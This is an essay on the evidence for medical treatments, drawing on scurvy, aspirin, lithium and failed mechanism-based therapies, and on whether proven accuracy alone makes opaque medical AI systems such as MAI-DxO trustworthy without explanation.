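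Researchers can make this correction if they have a record of how ill each patient was, but doctors may not have recorded the confounder, or even thought of it. In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers assign the treatment at random. The assignment doesn't depend on severity, wealth, genes or anything else about the patient, so the groups have the same mix on average, and p(B | A) within the trial equals p(B | do(A)) apart from chance differences, which tend to be smaller in larger trials. Many trials also give the comparison group a placebo, an inert imitation of the drug, because patients and doctors who know who is being treated may behave differently.

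This reasoning doesn't depend on how the drug works. On Woodward's interventionist account, assigning treatment by coin toss is close to an ideal experiment, because it changes the patients' treatment and nothing else about them. But the result is an average for the people in the trial, and it may hide that the drug helped some of them and harmed others.

### Scurvy

Boge and Mosig's main historical example is scurvy, which killed enormous numbers of sailors. James Lind's 1747 experiment was a controlled trial, but he did not assign the treatments at random, although Boge and Mosig repeat the common description of it as the first randomized controlled trial (RCT).

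*Of the prevention of the scurvy* (Lind, 1753) describes twelve sailors with similar symptoms, whom Lind kept in the same quarters on the same basic diet. He gave each pair a different remedy: cider, a dilute acid called elixir of vitriol, vinegar, sea water, oranges and lemons, or a paste of garlic, mustard seed and other ingredients. Two of the worst patients got the sea water, so the groups were unequal from the start. Lind could have assigned the remedies by drawing lots. According to *'A Defence of Physick'*, two writers had proposed this for medical trials in the seventeenth century.

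The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men eating it was fit for duty, and the other recovered so well that Lind made him nurse to the rest. If Lind had assigned the men to remedies by lot, he could have calculated how likely this result was by chance. If none of the remedies did anything and two particular men were going to recover first anyway, the chance of both being drawn for the fruit would have been 1 in 66. Since Lind chose the pairs himself, nobody can calculate that chance for the real trial.

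Lind ranked cider as the second-best treatment for scurvy, probably wrongly. Hughes, in *James Lind and the Cure of Scurvy*, measured the vitamin C in modern cider. At that concentration, a quart a day supplies less than 4 milligrams, below the 5 to 10 that protect against scurvy. Either Lind's cider contained much more vitamin C, or the two men who drank it were lucky.

Lind was also wrong about the cause of scurvy, which he thought was mainly moisture in the air (Hemilä, 2022, *A brief history of vitamin C and its deficiency, scurvy*). He knew that vegetables prevented the disease but denied that a lack of them was enough to cause it, partly because ancient writers did not describe scurvy in besieged towns. Because fresh fruit spoils at sea, he recommended heating the juice for hours over nearly boiling water to make a syrup, which he promised would stay effective for several years. When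 Hughes followed the recipe, the juice lost half its vitamin C during preparation and 87% after four weeks in storage. There is no sign that Lind had tested the syrup on patients as he had tested the fruit. Such a test could have exposed the problem without any theory of scurvy.

The British Navy took 42 years to adopt lemon juice against scurvy. In a commentary for the James Lind Library, the historian Ulrich Tröhler argues that the delay was less foolish than it looks, because the Navy received many suggestions and Lind's syrup did not work. A rival remedy, malt extract, also had the support of the explorer James Cook and of Sir John Pringle, president of the Royal Society. Pringle's false theory that scurvy was a kind of putrefaction helped to delay the adoption of lemon juice. Statistics from ships and fleets gradually changed opinion. In the 1790s a fleet supplied with lemon juice reached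 Madras free of scurvy after nineteen weeks without entering a port, and in 1795 the Navy began to issue the juice widely. Scurvy almost disappeared from its ships, though the Navy had adopted the juice without a correct explanation of why it worked.

The Navy had no way of knowing which changes to the remedy were safe. In the second half of the nineteenth century, it replaced lemons with West Indian limes. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) compares two Arctic expeditions. The crew of the *Investigator*, which sailed in 1850 with lemon juice, stayed largely free of scurvy for two years, while the crews of the *Alert* and *Discovery*, which sailed in 1875 with lime juice, suffered badly by the end of their first winter. Failures like this reopened the question of what caused scurvy. *The understanding of scurvy during the heroic age of Antarctic exploration*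 (2011) describes how polar explorers at the start of the twentieth century still had to choose between theories that attributed scurvy to a lack of fruit and vegetables, poison in tinned food, dirt and damp, or acid in the blood.

In 1907 Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich produced scurvy in guinea pigs by feeding them a poor diet, which gave researchers an animal to experiment on. In 1932 Joseph Svirbely, working with Albert Szent-Györgyi, gave half a group of guinea pigs boiled food and the other half food enriched with hexuronic acid. The Science History Institute's *Albert Szent-Györgyi* recounts that the animals without it became ill and died, while the others flourished. Hexuronic acid was vitamin C, which the American chemist Charles King identified at about the same time.

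Boge and Mosig point out that this discovery answered questions that had undermined confidence in the citrus cure. Boiling and contact with copper destroy vitamin C, and limes contain less of it than lemons. Rats make their own vitamin C, so they do not get scurvy, but guinea pigs and humans cannot make it. The body needs the vitamin to produce collagen, the protein that holds tissue together.

They are right that the explanation made the cure more dependable, but they give it slightly too much credit. Animal feeding tests in the 1918 study had already shown that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as lemon juice and that preserved lime juice was useless. The experimenters did not know what the protective substance was. They needed only the idea that some foods contained one, and an animal that fell ill without it. Once vitamin C was identified, researchers no longer had to run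 a feeding test for every fruit and every method of preserving it. A chemist can measure the vitamin in a bottle of juice in an afternoon, whereas scurvy may take four to eight months to appear in someone on a bad diet.

### Aspirin and lithium

Aspirin went on sale around 1900, and *Aspirin*, a review of the drug's mechanism, notes that people used it widely for pain, fever and inflammation without knowing how it worked. In 1971 John Vane showed that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, hormone-like substances involved in all three.

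The mechanism also explains how aspirin helps prevent heart attacks. *Anti-platelet drugs and their necessary interaction with endothelial mediators* describes how aspirin permanently disables an enzyme that platelets, the cell fragments that form blood clots, need to signal to one another. Platelets cannot replace the enzyme, so the effect lasts for the rest of their seven-to-ten-day life. A small daily dose is therefore enough, and doctors now prescribe 75 to 100 milligrams instead of the 900 to 1,500 they once gave. But the Californian doctor Lawrence Craven was already giving aspirin to prevent heart attacks around 1950, before the mechanism was discovered, because he had noticed that patients who chewed aspirin gum bled more. Only later trials showed that it worked.

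Lithium has been used to treat bipolar disorder for three-quarters of a century, but how it works is still unexplained. The difficulty is that there are too many possible explanations. *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* (Sakrajda and Rybakowski, 2025) discusses effects on chemical signals inside cells, neurotransmitters, the immune system, biological rhythms and mitochondria, among others. For two decades, the dominant theory in research was that lithium works by depleting a substance called inositol in overactive neurons. *Lithium in Bipolar Disorder*, published in July 2026, describes the benefit as the combined result of several actions inside cells.

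Not knowing why lithium works makes it harder to develop better treatments. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* argues that if lithium worked mainly by blocking a messenger molecule called cyclic AMP, researchers should have been able to design better drugs that do the same, and they have not. This argument is not conclusive, since drug design fails for many reasons, but it shows that psychiatrists would hope to use an explanation to design better drugs. Boge and Mosig add that nobody knows which of lithium's effects produce the benefit and which only produce side effects. Without that knowledge, it is hard to keep the benefit while removing the side effects.

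Doctors also commonly use other treatments without fully understanding how they work. Blackman and Veerapen quote writers who mention paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery.

### Plausible mechanisms that misled

For most of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles under it and the nearby lymph nodes. William Halsted, who made the operation standard, believed that the cancer spread from the tumour through neighbouring tissue, so removing more tissue should save more lives. An American trial that began in 1971 compared this operation with removal of the breast alone, with or without radiotherapy, in 1,079 women whose lymph nodes seemed free of cancer. After 25 years, survival did not differ significantly between the groups. Halsted's false theory had made a disfiguring operation seem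 necessary for decades.

Cardiologists made a subtler mistake with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed in a preliminary test, then gave them one of the drugs or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats as doctors wanted, but they also appear to have triggered fatal rhythms in damaged hearts.

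The case for using beta-carotene, which the body converts to vitamin A, to prevent lung cancer was even stronger. People who ate more of it in fruit and vegetables had less lung cancer, and beta-carotene neutralises molecules that can damage DNA. In a Finnish trial of 29,133 male smokers, those who took it developed 18% more lung cancers. The American Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial, which combined it with vitamin A, stopped early, in 1996, with 28% more lung cancers and 17% more deaths among those who took the supplements.

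Failures like these are common. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development are never approved for any disease, although almost all of them start with a theory of how they should work.

In 2019 the amyloid theory of Alzheimer's disease looked like another explanation that would not lead to an effective treatment. It holds that deposits of a protein called amyloid help to cause the disease, and a long series of drugs aimed at amyloid had failed. Since then American regulators have approved two antibodies that clear the deposits and slow the disease, lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. In lecanemab's main trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's took the antibody or a placebo for 18 months. Those on lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale, 27% less than the 1.66 points for those on placebo. Scans showed brain swelling in 12.6% of the lecanemab group, compared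 with 1.7% of the placebo group.

Amyloid therefore probably does contribute to the disease, and the earlier failures did not refute the theory. Some of those drugs may have removed too little amyloid or come too late. But doctors could not have learned from the theory how small the benefit would be, or whether it was worth the risk of swelling. The regulators had tried relying on the mechanism in 2021, when they approved another antibody, aducanumab, because it cleared amyloid. Its two main trials had given conflicting results about whether it helped patients, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

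### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences takes both evidence that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, which defends a later version of the view, explains that correlation is not enough because it could also result from confounding, from the supposed effect influencing the supposed cause, from biased selection of participants or from chance. Evidence of a mechanism makes these alternatives less likely, but it is not enough either, because the mechanism may be too weak to matter or another may cancel its effect.

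Smoking is the best case for the thesis, since researchers could not ethically assign people to smoke for decades. The statistician Ronald Fisher argued that the correlation between smoking and lung cancer did not prove causation, and suggested that the same genes might lead people to smoke and give them cancer. Boge and Mosig, following Pearl, describe how an intermediate step helps. If smoking causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs, researchers can test each link separately. In 1953, for example, researchers produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin, a result that a gene that makes people want to smoke cannot explain.

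Evidence-based medicine, a movement that asks doctors to base decisions on the best available research, gives mechanisms a much lower place in its hierarchies of evidence. In the 2011 version from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, systematic reviews of randomised trials are at the top for questions about treatment, and reasoning from mechanisms is at the bottom. Researchers can nearly always think of a mechanism by which a treatment ought to work, as they did for mastectomy and the heart drugs, so having one is only weak evidence that the treatment works.

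Aspirin and lithium are an obvious problem for Russo and Williamson's thesis, because doctors were right to accept that both drugs work before anyone had found the mechanism. Defenders reply that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. This answers the objection, but it means the requirement adds almost nothing for treatments with good trials. If a large, well-run trial shows that patients recover because they took a pill, then something in the body must connect the pill with the recovery, so the trial is itself evidence that a mechanism exists.

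Knowing how a treatment could work still matters when the trials are poor or the result is hard to believe. Some trials of homeopathy have had positive results, although many of its remedies are so dilute that they probably contain none of the original substance. Someone who relied only on the hierarchy of evidence, which ranks trials above reasoning about mechanisms, would have to take these results at face value. It is more reasonable to suspect chance or bias, because no known mechanism could produce the effect.

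Beta-carotene is a harder case because both a correlation and a mechanism supported its use, yet it caused harm. Russo and Williamson could answer that neither was well established. The correlation came from people who chose their own diets and may have been healthier in other ways, and nobody had shown that the supplement protects human lungs. That is a fair answer, but only the trials showed how weak the evidence was. Two mediocre pieces of evidence for the same conclusion can mislead more than one, because each seems to confirm the other.

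*Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health* discusses a criticism of the hierarchies by the economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who oppose relying on RCTs above all other evidence. They argue that a trial's result is useful only in combination with other knowledge. The result shows that a treatment worked for the participants, who are often younger and have fewer other illnesses than the patients a doctor sees. To decide whether it will work for an 80-year-old with kidney disease, a doctor has to know something about why it worked, such as whether the kidneys remove the drug from the blood.

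A hierarchy also ranks methods, but what matters is the quality of the particular study. A trial of twelve people can be worse evidence than years of careful laboratory work. This is a good reason not to apply the ranking mechanically, but it does not make mechanisms as strong as trials as evidence. Large trials have repeatedly overturned well-supported mechanisms, and it is hard to find a case where a mechanism rightly overturned a large, well-run trial of whether a treatment helped the people who took it.

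### What a mechanism adds to a successful trial

This asymmetry exists because a mechanism describes one route from a treatment to its outcome, while most treatments affect the body by several. Encainide and flecainide prevented extra heartbeats by one route but caused deadly rhythms by another. Cardiologists would have needed to know every route and its strength to calculate the overall effect on survival. The trial measured that effect directly by counting deaths.

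A randomized controlled trial (RCT) measures a treatment's effect only for the version that the participants received, and only for as long as the trial lasts. The British trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis, which the statistician Austin Bradford Hill designed in the 1940s and which many regard as the first modern RCT, shows why the duration matters. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 who had only bed rest. *Protocol*, a plan for a review of research on face masks, recounts that Bradford Hill still did not consider the drug's effectiveness established, because there was evidence that the bacteria could become resistant to it. After five years, 32 of the patients who had received streptomycin and 35 of the others had died.

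The mechanism of resistance also suggested a remedy. Streptomycin kills most of the bacteria but leaves a few resistant ones, which then multiply. A second drug that attacks the bacteria in a different way should kill most of the survivors. Researchers tested this in another trial by adding para-aminosalicylic acid to streptomycin, and resistance became much rarer. They could not have got the idea for the combination from the six-month death counts, but they needed the further trial to know that it worked.

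When doctors don't know why a treatment works, they can partly make up for this by watching the patient closely. Lithium becomes poisonous at concentrations not far above those that help, so people who take it have regular blood tests, and their doctors adjust the dose to keep the level within a range that experience has shown to be reasonably safe. Doctors can do this without knowing how lithium steadies mood, but they need to know what to measure, which they learned partly from patients who were poisoned.

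## Is proven accuracy enough to make a medical AI system trustworthy?

Doctors rely on lithium because of its results, although nobody can say how it works. London (2019) argued that doctors should judge AI systems the same way. On this view, doctors have good reason to use a system that has proved accurate at a medical task, and would harm patients by rejecting it for a less accurate one that people can understand.

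### London's argument

London begins with the expectation that experts can justify their advice by citing causes. Structural engineers can do this. They know how the ground, the materials and the traffic affect a bridge, they can calculate whether a design will stand, and they can tell a town council which features it is free to change. London's argument that medicine is different has four premises and a conclusion:

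1. Doctors often do not know what causes a disease or how a treatment works.
2. Doctors' own judgement is often opaque, even to themselves.
3. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better guide to what works than theory.
4. A less accurate system misses more diseases and sends more people for unnecessary tests.
5. Therefore, medicine should not require AI systems to be explainable at the expense of accuracy.

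The histories of aspirin and radical mastectomy support the premises about causes and testing. London adds that half of the drugs that reach the last stage of clinical trials fail there. The preference for testing goes back at least to Aristotle, who thought that someone who knows from experience that chicken is healthy will do more good than someone who knows only that lean meat is healthy.

The premise about judgement is that when a patient differs from the people in the trials, doctors adjust for age, sex and other illnesses but often cannot say exactly what information they used. An equally qualified colleague might decide differently. If someone asks doctors for their reasons, they may make up plausible ones afterwards.

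London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients outweigh the loss of accuracy. On this view, a hospital may choose a slightly less accurate system that demonstrably helps patients more. London doubts that interpretability will often bring such benefits, because a model learns associations, not causes. For example, a system might predict that patients are more likely to return to hospital if their records contain a negative cocaine test. A doctor who knew this still wouldn't know what the negative test indicates, or how to keep the patient out of hospital.

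The premises about ignorance and opaque judgement show that medicine already tolerates a lack of explanation. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) accept that this is a powerful argument against banning black boxes, but point out that interpretable systems could still have advantages that make them preferable.

The comparison with lithium is also imperfect. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who notes that doctors know which factors they weighed when they prescribed lithium, and can decide against it if the trials included few people of the patient's age or ethnicity, but do not know which factors a black box used. Blackman and Veerapen reply that doctors can still compare the patient with the people in the training data. This works for age and ethnicity, which a description of the data would normally include. It would not have helped with the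 pneumonia network that used the hospital as a cue, because no description of the patients would have mentioned the marks on the X-rays that identified the hospital.

### The asthma example

People who want interpretable models often cite work by the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues, who wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. By London's account, a neural network made more accurate predictions than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment more than offset their higher risk. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change the weight given to asthma.

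London replies that the network made no mistake if its task was to predict who would die under current care. Suppose that a hospital sends asthmatic patients to intensive care, where 5% of them die, and other patients to an ordinary ward, where 10% die. If the asthmatic patients went to the ordinary ward, 20% of them would die. A model that predicts 5% for asthmatic patients and 10% for the others is correct under current care, and the hospital could use it to find patients who need more care than they now receive. But if the hospital used it to decide who can do without intensive care, the death rate among asthmatic patients would rise from 5% to 20%. The model only predicts what happens under current treatment, while that decision depends on what would happen if doctors changed the treatment, which Pearl writes with the do-operator.

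London concludes that developers should state which decision a system is for, test it on that decision, and restrict it to that use. This recommendation identifies the error correctly but is less convincing as an argument against interpretability. A test on past patients would not reveal the danger, because the model predicts their outcomes correctly. A trial that moved "low-risk" patients out of intensive care would reveal it, but only after patients died. A doctor who could see that the model treats asthma as a sign of lower risk would object before the trial began.

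London could answer that people can find the problem without examining how the model works, by asking what care the patients received. Even a simple model would learn the danger of asthma from records that included that care. But someone has to think of asking this about every condition that changes how hospitals treat people, not only asthma.

### Reliability without insight

A record of accuracy concerns past cases, and London says little about why it justifies believing the next output. Computational reliabilism tries to explain why. Durán and Nico Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in 2018, and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. It is based on process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see in good light, even if they know nothing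 about the retina. Similarly, researchers are justified in believing an algorithm's results if they are usually correct.

*Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism* (Durán, 2023) describes the rival view that we may believe an output because we can see how the algorithm computed it. Durán and Jongsma object that a black box needs a second algorithm to make its workings visible, and someone then has to decide whether to trust that algorithm too.

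Since nobody can check every output in advance, computational reliabilism relies on indicators of reliability. The original account has four:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program computes what its designers specified, and validation compares its results with known facts.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether other models that are unlikely to share the same errors give the same result.
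- The history of successful and failed uses of the method.
- Expert knowledge, which specialists use to judge whether the design and the results make sense.

A hospital can have evidence of all four without being able to follow the calculation behind a single diagnosis.

Durán (2025) contrasts this view with the reliabilism of the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which ties reliability to the proportion of correct results. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán 2026) extends the account to machine learning across the sciences and draws its reliability indicators from a wider range of sources, including formal methods, performance metrics, the competence of experts and the culture of a research field. The indicators now cover how people specify, code, use and maintain an algorithm. This makes the view more realistic, since a hospital can make a good system unreliable by using it on the wrong patients or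 failing to maintain it.

The indicators can be favourable even when the algorithm is unreliable. A doctor who knew only how well the pneumonia network did at its own hospitals would have had good indicators for a tool that was poor. Durán could say that the doctor's belief was never justified, because the network was not reliable. That reply is consistent, but it does not help the doctor, who has only the indicators to go on.

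A system's reliability also depends on how one describes its process. The same calculation can be described as "classifying X-rays from these two hospital systems" or "classifying chest X-rays", but the success rate differs between the two. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every form of reliabilism. A claim that a system is reliable therefore means little unless it specifies the patients, the equipment and the task.

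Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that an assessment of reliability must also consider the people who use the system and what is at stake for those it affects. An error rate that is acceptable for sorting a waiting list may be too high for stopping a treatment. They add that anyone who acts on a result needs a justification available to them, which usually requires institutions to divide the work of checking. Durán and Jongsma themselves do not think a reliable result alone justifies what a doctor does with it. They also oppose giving up on explanation, so their position is more moderate than the claim that accuracy is enough.

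### A score of 83%

The harm done by rejecting an opaque system depends on how much better it is than the alternatives. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* in which the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases. Generalist doctors who could consult reference materials diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. If the first result held for real patients, a hospital that left 100 very hard cases to generalists because nobody can follow the system's calculations would make 47 fewer correct diagnoses.

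*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system and the test. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one watches costs, and one checks for consistency. The panel's discussion is an output of the model, just as the diagnosis is, so it does not necessarily show what produced the diagnosis, even though it may look like an explanation.

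The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the 304 hard cases between 2017 and 2025. Each begins with a summary of two or three sentences. The doctor or system then asks questions and orders tests before giving a diagnosis. A separate language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only the information requested. If the file lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper generates a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was not relevant. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its answers flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model grades the diagnosis, counting it as correct if any error would leave the treatment largely unchanged. The team kept 56 of the newest cases hidden during development, partly to check that the models had not memorised the answers.

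This test is much more demanding than a multiple-choice exam, but it still leaves out a lot of medicine. Real laboratories sometimes return misleading results, but the Gatekeeper's invented results are designed to fit the rest of the case. Its answers are also in clear clinical language, without the forgotten details and contradictions of real patients' accounts. The journal's cases involve unusual patients who have a disease to find, so they can't be used to measure how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in someone who is well.

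The doctors' score also depends on the test conditions. The Korean news site iNews24 (2026) reports that doctors without reference materials scored 22%, and that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study with a narrower gap, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for doctors.

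Most importantly, the simulation did not show what happens to patients (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. By Durán's standards, MAI-DxO has impressive validation on simulated cases but almost no history of use.

### What the score measures, and where it holds

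An accuracy figure also depends on what counts as a correct answer. Pierce, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, illustrate this with acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function that ranges from fairly harmless to fatal. A review of models that predict it found 44 different definitions. Most of the models claimed to follow the same international standard, but most interpretations of that standard left out urine output, the standard's best predictor of how patients will fare. Even "patient weight" could mean measured, estimated or ideal weight. Doctors who receive an accurate warning of "kidney injury" may therefore not know which condition it predicts or whether to treat it. Pierce and colleagues hold that accuracy can be relied on only when terms are clearly defined, and this kind of transparency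 does not require anyone to understand the network.

A more common objection is that a drug's effect usually transfers from one hospital to another, but a model's performance may not. Blackman and Veerapen quote writers who cite a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. It outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand produced many images that it could not grade.

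Blackman and Veerapen reply that poor transfer is a fault in the algorithm or its training data, which transparent development and testing can reveal. They add that a model with a sensible-looking explanation may also fail elsewhere. The Thai case supports them, since nobody could have learned about the hospital's lamps from even a perfect explanation of the network. But their reply also means that proven accuracy establishes less than it first seems to. A hospital that doesn't know what a system depends on can't tell which differences from the test sites matter, so it has to test the system again on its own patients.

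Pierce and colleagues also note that some algorithms, unlike drugs such as aspirin, change how they work as they receive new data. A test result for such an algorithm applies only to the version that researchers tested.

### From accurate diagnoses to healthier patients

Hatherley and colleagues object that London assumes more accurate systems make patients healthier. A correct diagnosis helps only if a doctor believes it, acts on it and has an effective treatment. In the Copenhagen trial of emergency calls, for example, the software's alerts made no clear difference to the dispatchers' performance.

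The accusation is not entirely fair, because London would not accept a high score on old images as sufficient. He wants researchers to compare AI systems with standard care in trials that measure outcomes important to patients. The objection also applies to interpretable systems, which may be just as useless in practice. It is a good argument for measuring benefit as well as accuracy, but it does not by itself favour explanation.

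Hatherley and colleagues also argue that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, a habit psychologists call algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts in the field and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque. Doctors fit this description well. Some also want something other than maximum accuracy. In a study of pathologists, one participant was happy for a system merely to point out suspicious areas, saying that "it doesn't have to be very accurate", because the pathologist would examine them anyway.

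A less accurate system could lead to better decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose doctors alone are right in 70% of cases, an opaque system in 90% and an interpretable one in 85%. If doctors follow the opaque system in half of all cases, regardless of whether it is right, and use their own judgement in the rest, they will be right 80% of the time. If they follow the interpretable system in four-fifths of cases, they will be right 82% of the time. The advantage disappears if they follow the interpretable system in two-thirds of cases or fewer.

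This shows that London's conclusion does not follow from accuracy alone. But the argument holds only if doctors follow interpretable systems more often without also becoming more willing to follow bad advice. It is also partly about trust rather than trustworthiness. Hatherley and colleagues say that even if doctors' preference for interpretable systems is a prejudice, developers have a reason to respect it, because an unused system helps no one. A hospital could instead try to change the doctors' attitude, for example by showing them the system's record.

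Hatherley and colleagues do not think that post hoc explanations solve the problem, because these explanations only approximate the model and often give a doctor too little information to settle a disagreement with it. The researchers are more hopeful about inherently interpretable models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that these can often match the accuracy of black boxes, especially on data such as blood pressure and age, where each number already has a clear meaning. Where Rudin is right, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box, because the interpretable model is just as accurate. The conflict remains for tasks where no interpretable model is nearly as accurate, and MAI-DxO has no obvious interpretable alternative.

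### Who answers for the decision?

Christian Herzog objects that trust requires justification and accountability as well as accuracy. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, develops a similar view with an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. An opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and recommends removing both breasts. It lists the side effects but doesn't explain why this option is better than a less drastic one. Her doctor can tell her that the system is usually right, but that is not enough for the two of them to make the decision together. Holm limits the claim to decisions of this kind and accepts that accuracy may be enough for others.

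One could reply that the patient needs reasons for the operation, not for the system's output. Her doctor could know nothing about the network and still tell her how long women with similar tumours lived after each treatment. If no such evidence supports the recommendation, she has good reason to doubt it. Pierce and colleagues similarly hold that accuracy is usually enough to justify treating today's patient, and that causal explanation is valuable mainly because it improves the care of future patients.

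The reply works for facts about survival but not for the ranking of treatments. To rank them, a system has to weigh a longer life against the loss of both breasts, and an accuracy test cannot show whether it weighs them as this patient would. Holm is right that treatment decisions include such value judgements. The patient and her doctor need to know what the system counts as a good result, even if they never learn how it calculates the chances of achieving it.

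Accountability raises a separate problem. Hatherley observes that it would be odd to blame an AI system for a fatal mistake, so people look to its designers, the doctor or the hospital. Holm thinks that doctors who carry this responsibility should be able to justify what they do. London proposes restricting each system to the tasks for which it has passed tests. A doctor who uses it for anything else is then clearly at fault. But even when everyone follows the rules, a system that is right 83% of the time is wrong in 17 cases out of 100. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for these errors, but the hospital still has to find out whether they have a common cause that it could remove.

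### Justifying an output without explaining it

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that the debate has confused two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is what counts in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John suspects he has a blood-borne disease and gives blood because the donation service will test it. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting other people at risk.

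Babic and colleagues compare the review of an AI system with an appeal in an American court. The appeal judges ask whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound and whether the trial judge made legal errors. They do not try to discover what motivated the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor who favours the police. Babic and colleagues want people to judge AI outputs in a similar way, by asking for a justification, which does not need to describe how the model works. Post hoc methods such as LIME are meant to provide the equivalent of a motivating reason but produce only a simplified substitute model.

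Suppose an algorithm places a patient low on the waiting list for a kidney. Justifying this ranking would involve comparing him with others on the list by how urgently he needs a transplant, how likely it is to succeed and how long he would probably live afterwards. The justification would also have to respect moral limits, such as a ban on using race. Babic and colleagues think people have to supply this justification because a machine should not decide which values take priority. They conclude that a model can be trustworthy without an explanation if it is both reliable and justifiable.

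Understanding how an algorithm works is an improvement on accuracy alone, because there may be no correct waiting list to test the algorithm against. But understanding does not guarantee trust. To show this, Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm that reduces patients' chances by a tenth if they drive a red sports car.

But the same example exposes a weakness in their proposal. If the rule about cars were inside a black box, the hospital could give each affected patient a respectable medical justification for a low place on the list, without anyone knowing that the car was the real reason. Checking the overall pattern of results would reveal the rule only if someone had recorded what patients drive. The comparison with courts has the same limit. Babic and colleagues concede that an appeal judge would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe. A classifier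 that relies on the hospital's name instead of the patient's lungs has a similar fault, which nobody can discover without investigating what the output depends on.

For a diagnosis, doctors can sometimes do without that investigation because they can check the answer. If MAI-DxO suggests histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, and a laboratory finds the fungus in the patient's tissue, the doctor has good reason to treat it, whatever led the system to suggest it. Predictions are harder to justify this way. Babic and colleagues mention a Stanford system that estimates whether a patient will die within three to twelve months, so that doctors can offer palliative care. By the time anyone can check the estimate, the patient and the doctors have already made the decisions that relied on it. When they make those decisions, they have to rely on the system's record with earlier patients and assume that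 this patient resembles those patients in whatever respects the system uses.

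## What does an experimentally tested explanation add to proven accuracy?

Boge and Mosig want researchers to find out by experiment what an AI system relies on, so that doctors do not have to depend on its record alone. They do not dispute the value of trials, and they see no point in asking why a treatment or an AI system works before someone has established that it does. But they argue that even after a trial has shown that something works and people have adopted it, it will eventually fail somewhere and nobody will be able to say why. Such failures erode confidence in it even where it still works. With an explanation that has survived experimental tests, people can work out when to expect success or failure.

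### Was scurvy a failure of explanation or of testing?

Boge and Mosig's model for this is the citrus remedy for scurvy, whose failures remained a puzzle until the discovery of vitamin C. They write that the unanswered questions undermined the remedy's trustworthiness, but people made two separate mistakes. Some lost faith in fresh lemons even though they worked, and others kept trusting preserved lime juice that didn't. The explanation helped with both because it gave people a way to tell which juice would work.

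A sceptic could reply that the Navy needed quality control more than biochemistry. If it had tested every batch of juice, it would have found the weak ones, as the feeding tests of 1918 did, without knowing what had weakened them. By the same reasoning, a hospital considering an AI system only needs to test it on its own patients.

The sceptic is right that tests would have caught the failures, but the Navy would have needed a new test for every change in how it prepared or stored the juice. The discovery of the vitamin made most of these tests unnecessary. It also let chemists make the vitamin cheaply without fruit, an idea they would not have got from batch testing.

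Batch testing is easier for AI than it was for juice. A hospital can run a classifier on its old scans without putting anyone at risk, whereas the Navy would have had to wait to see whether sailors fell ill. But the hospital has to repeat the test whenever it replaces a scanner, unless it knows the system does not depend on the scanner. The scurvy case therefore supports a more modest claim than Boge and Mosig's, which is that an explanation reduces the number of tests people need and helps them choose which to run, though they still need some. Boge and Mosig expect some AI systems to pass trials and then work well for years in many places without any explanation.

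The comparison also holds only if an explanation of an AI system can be as informative as the discovery of vitamin C. That depends on what researchers would be testing.

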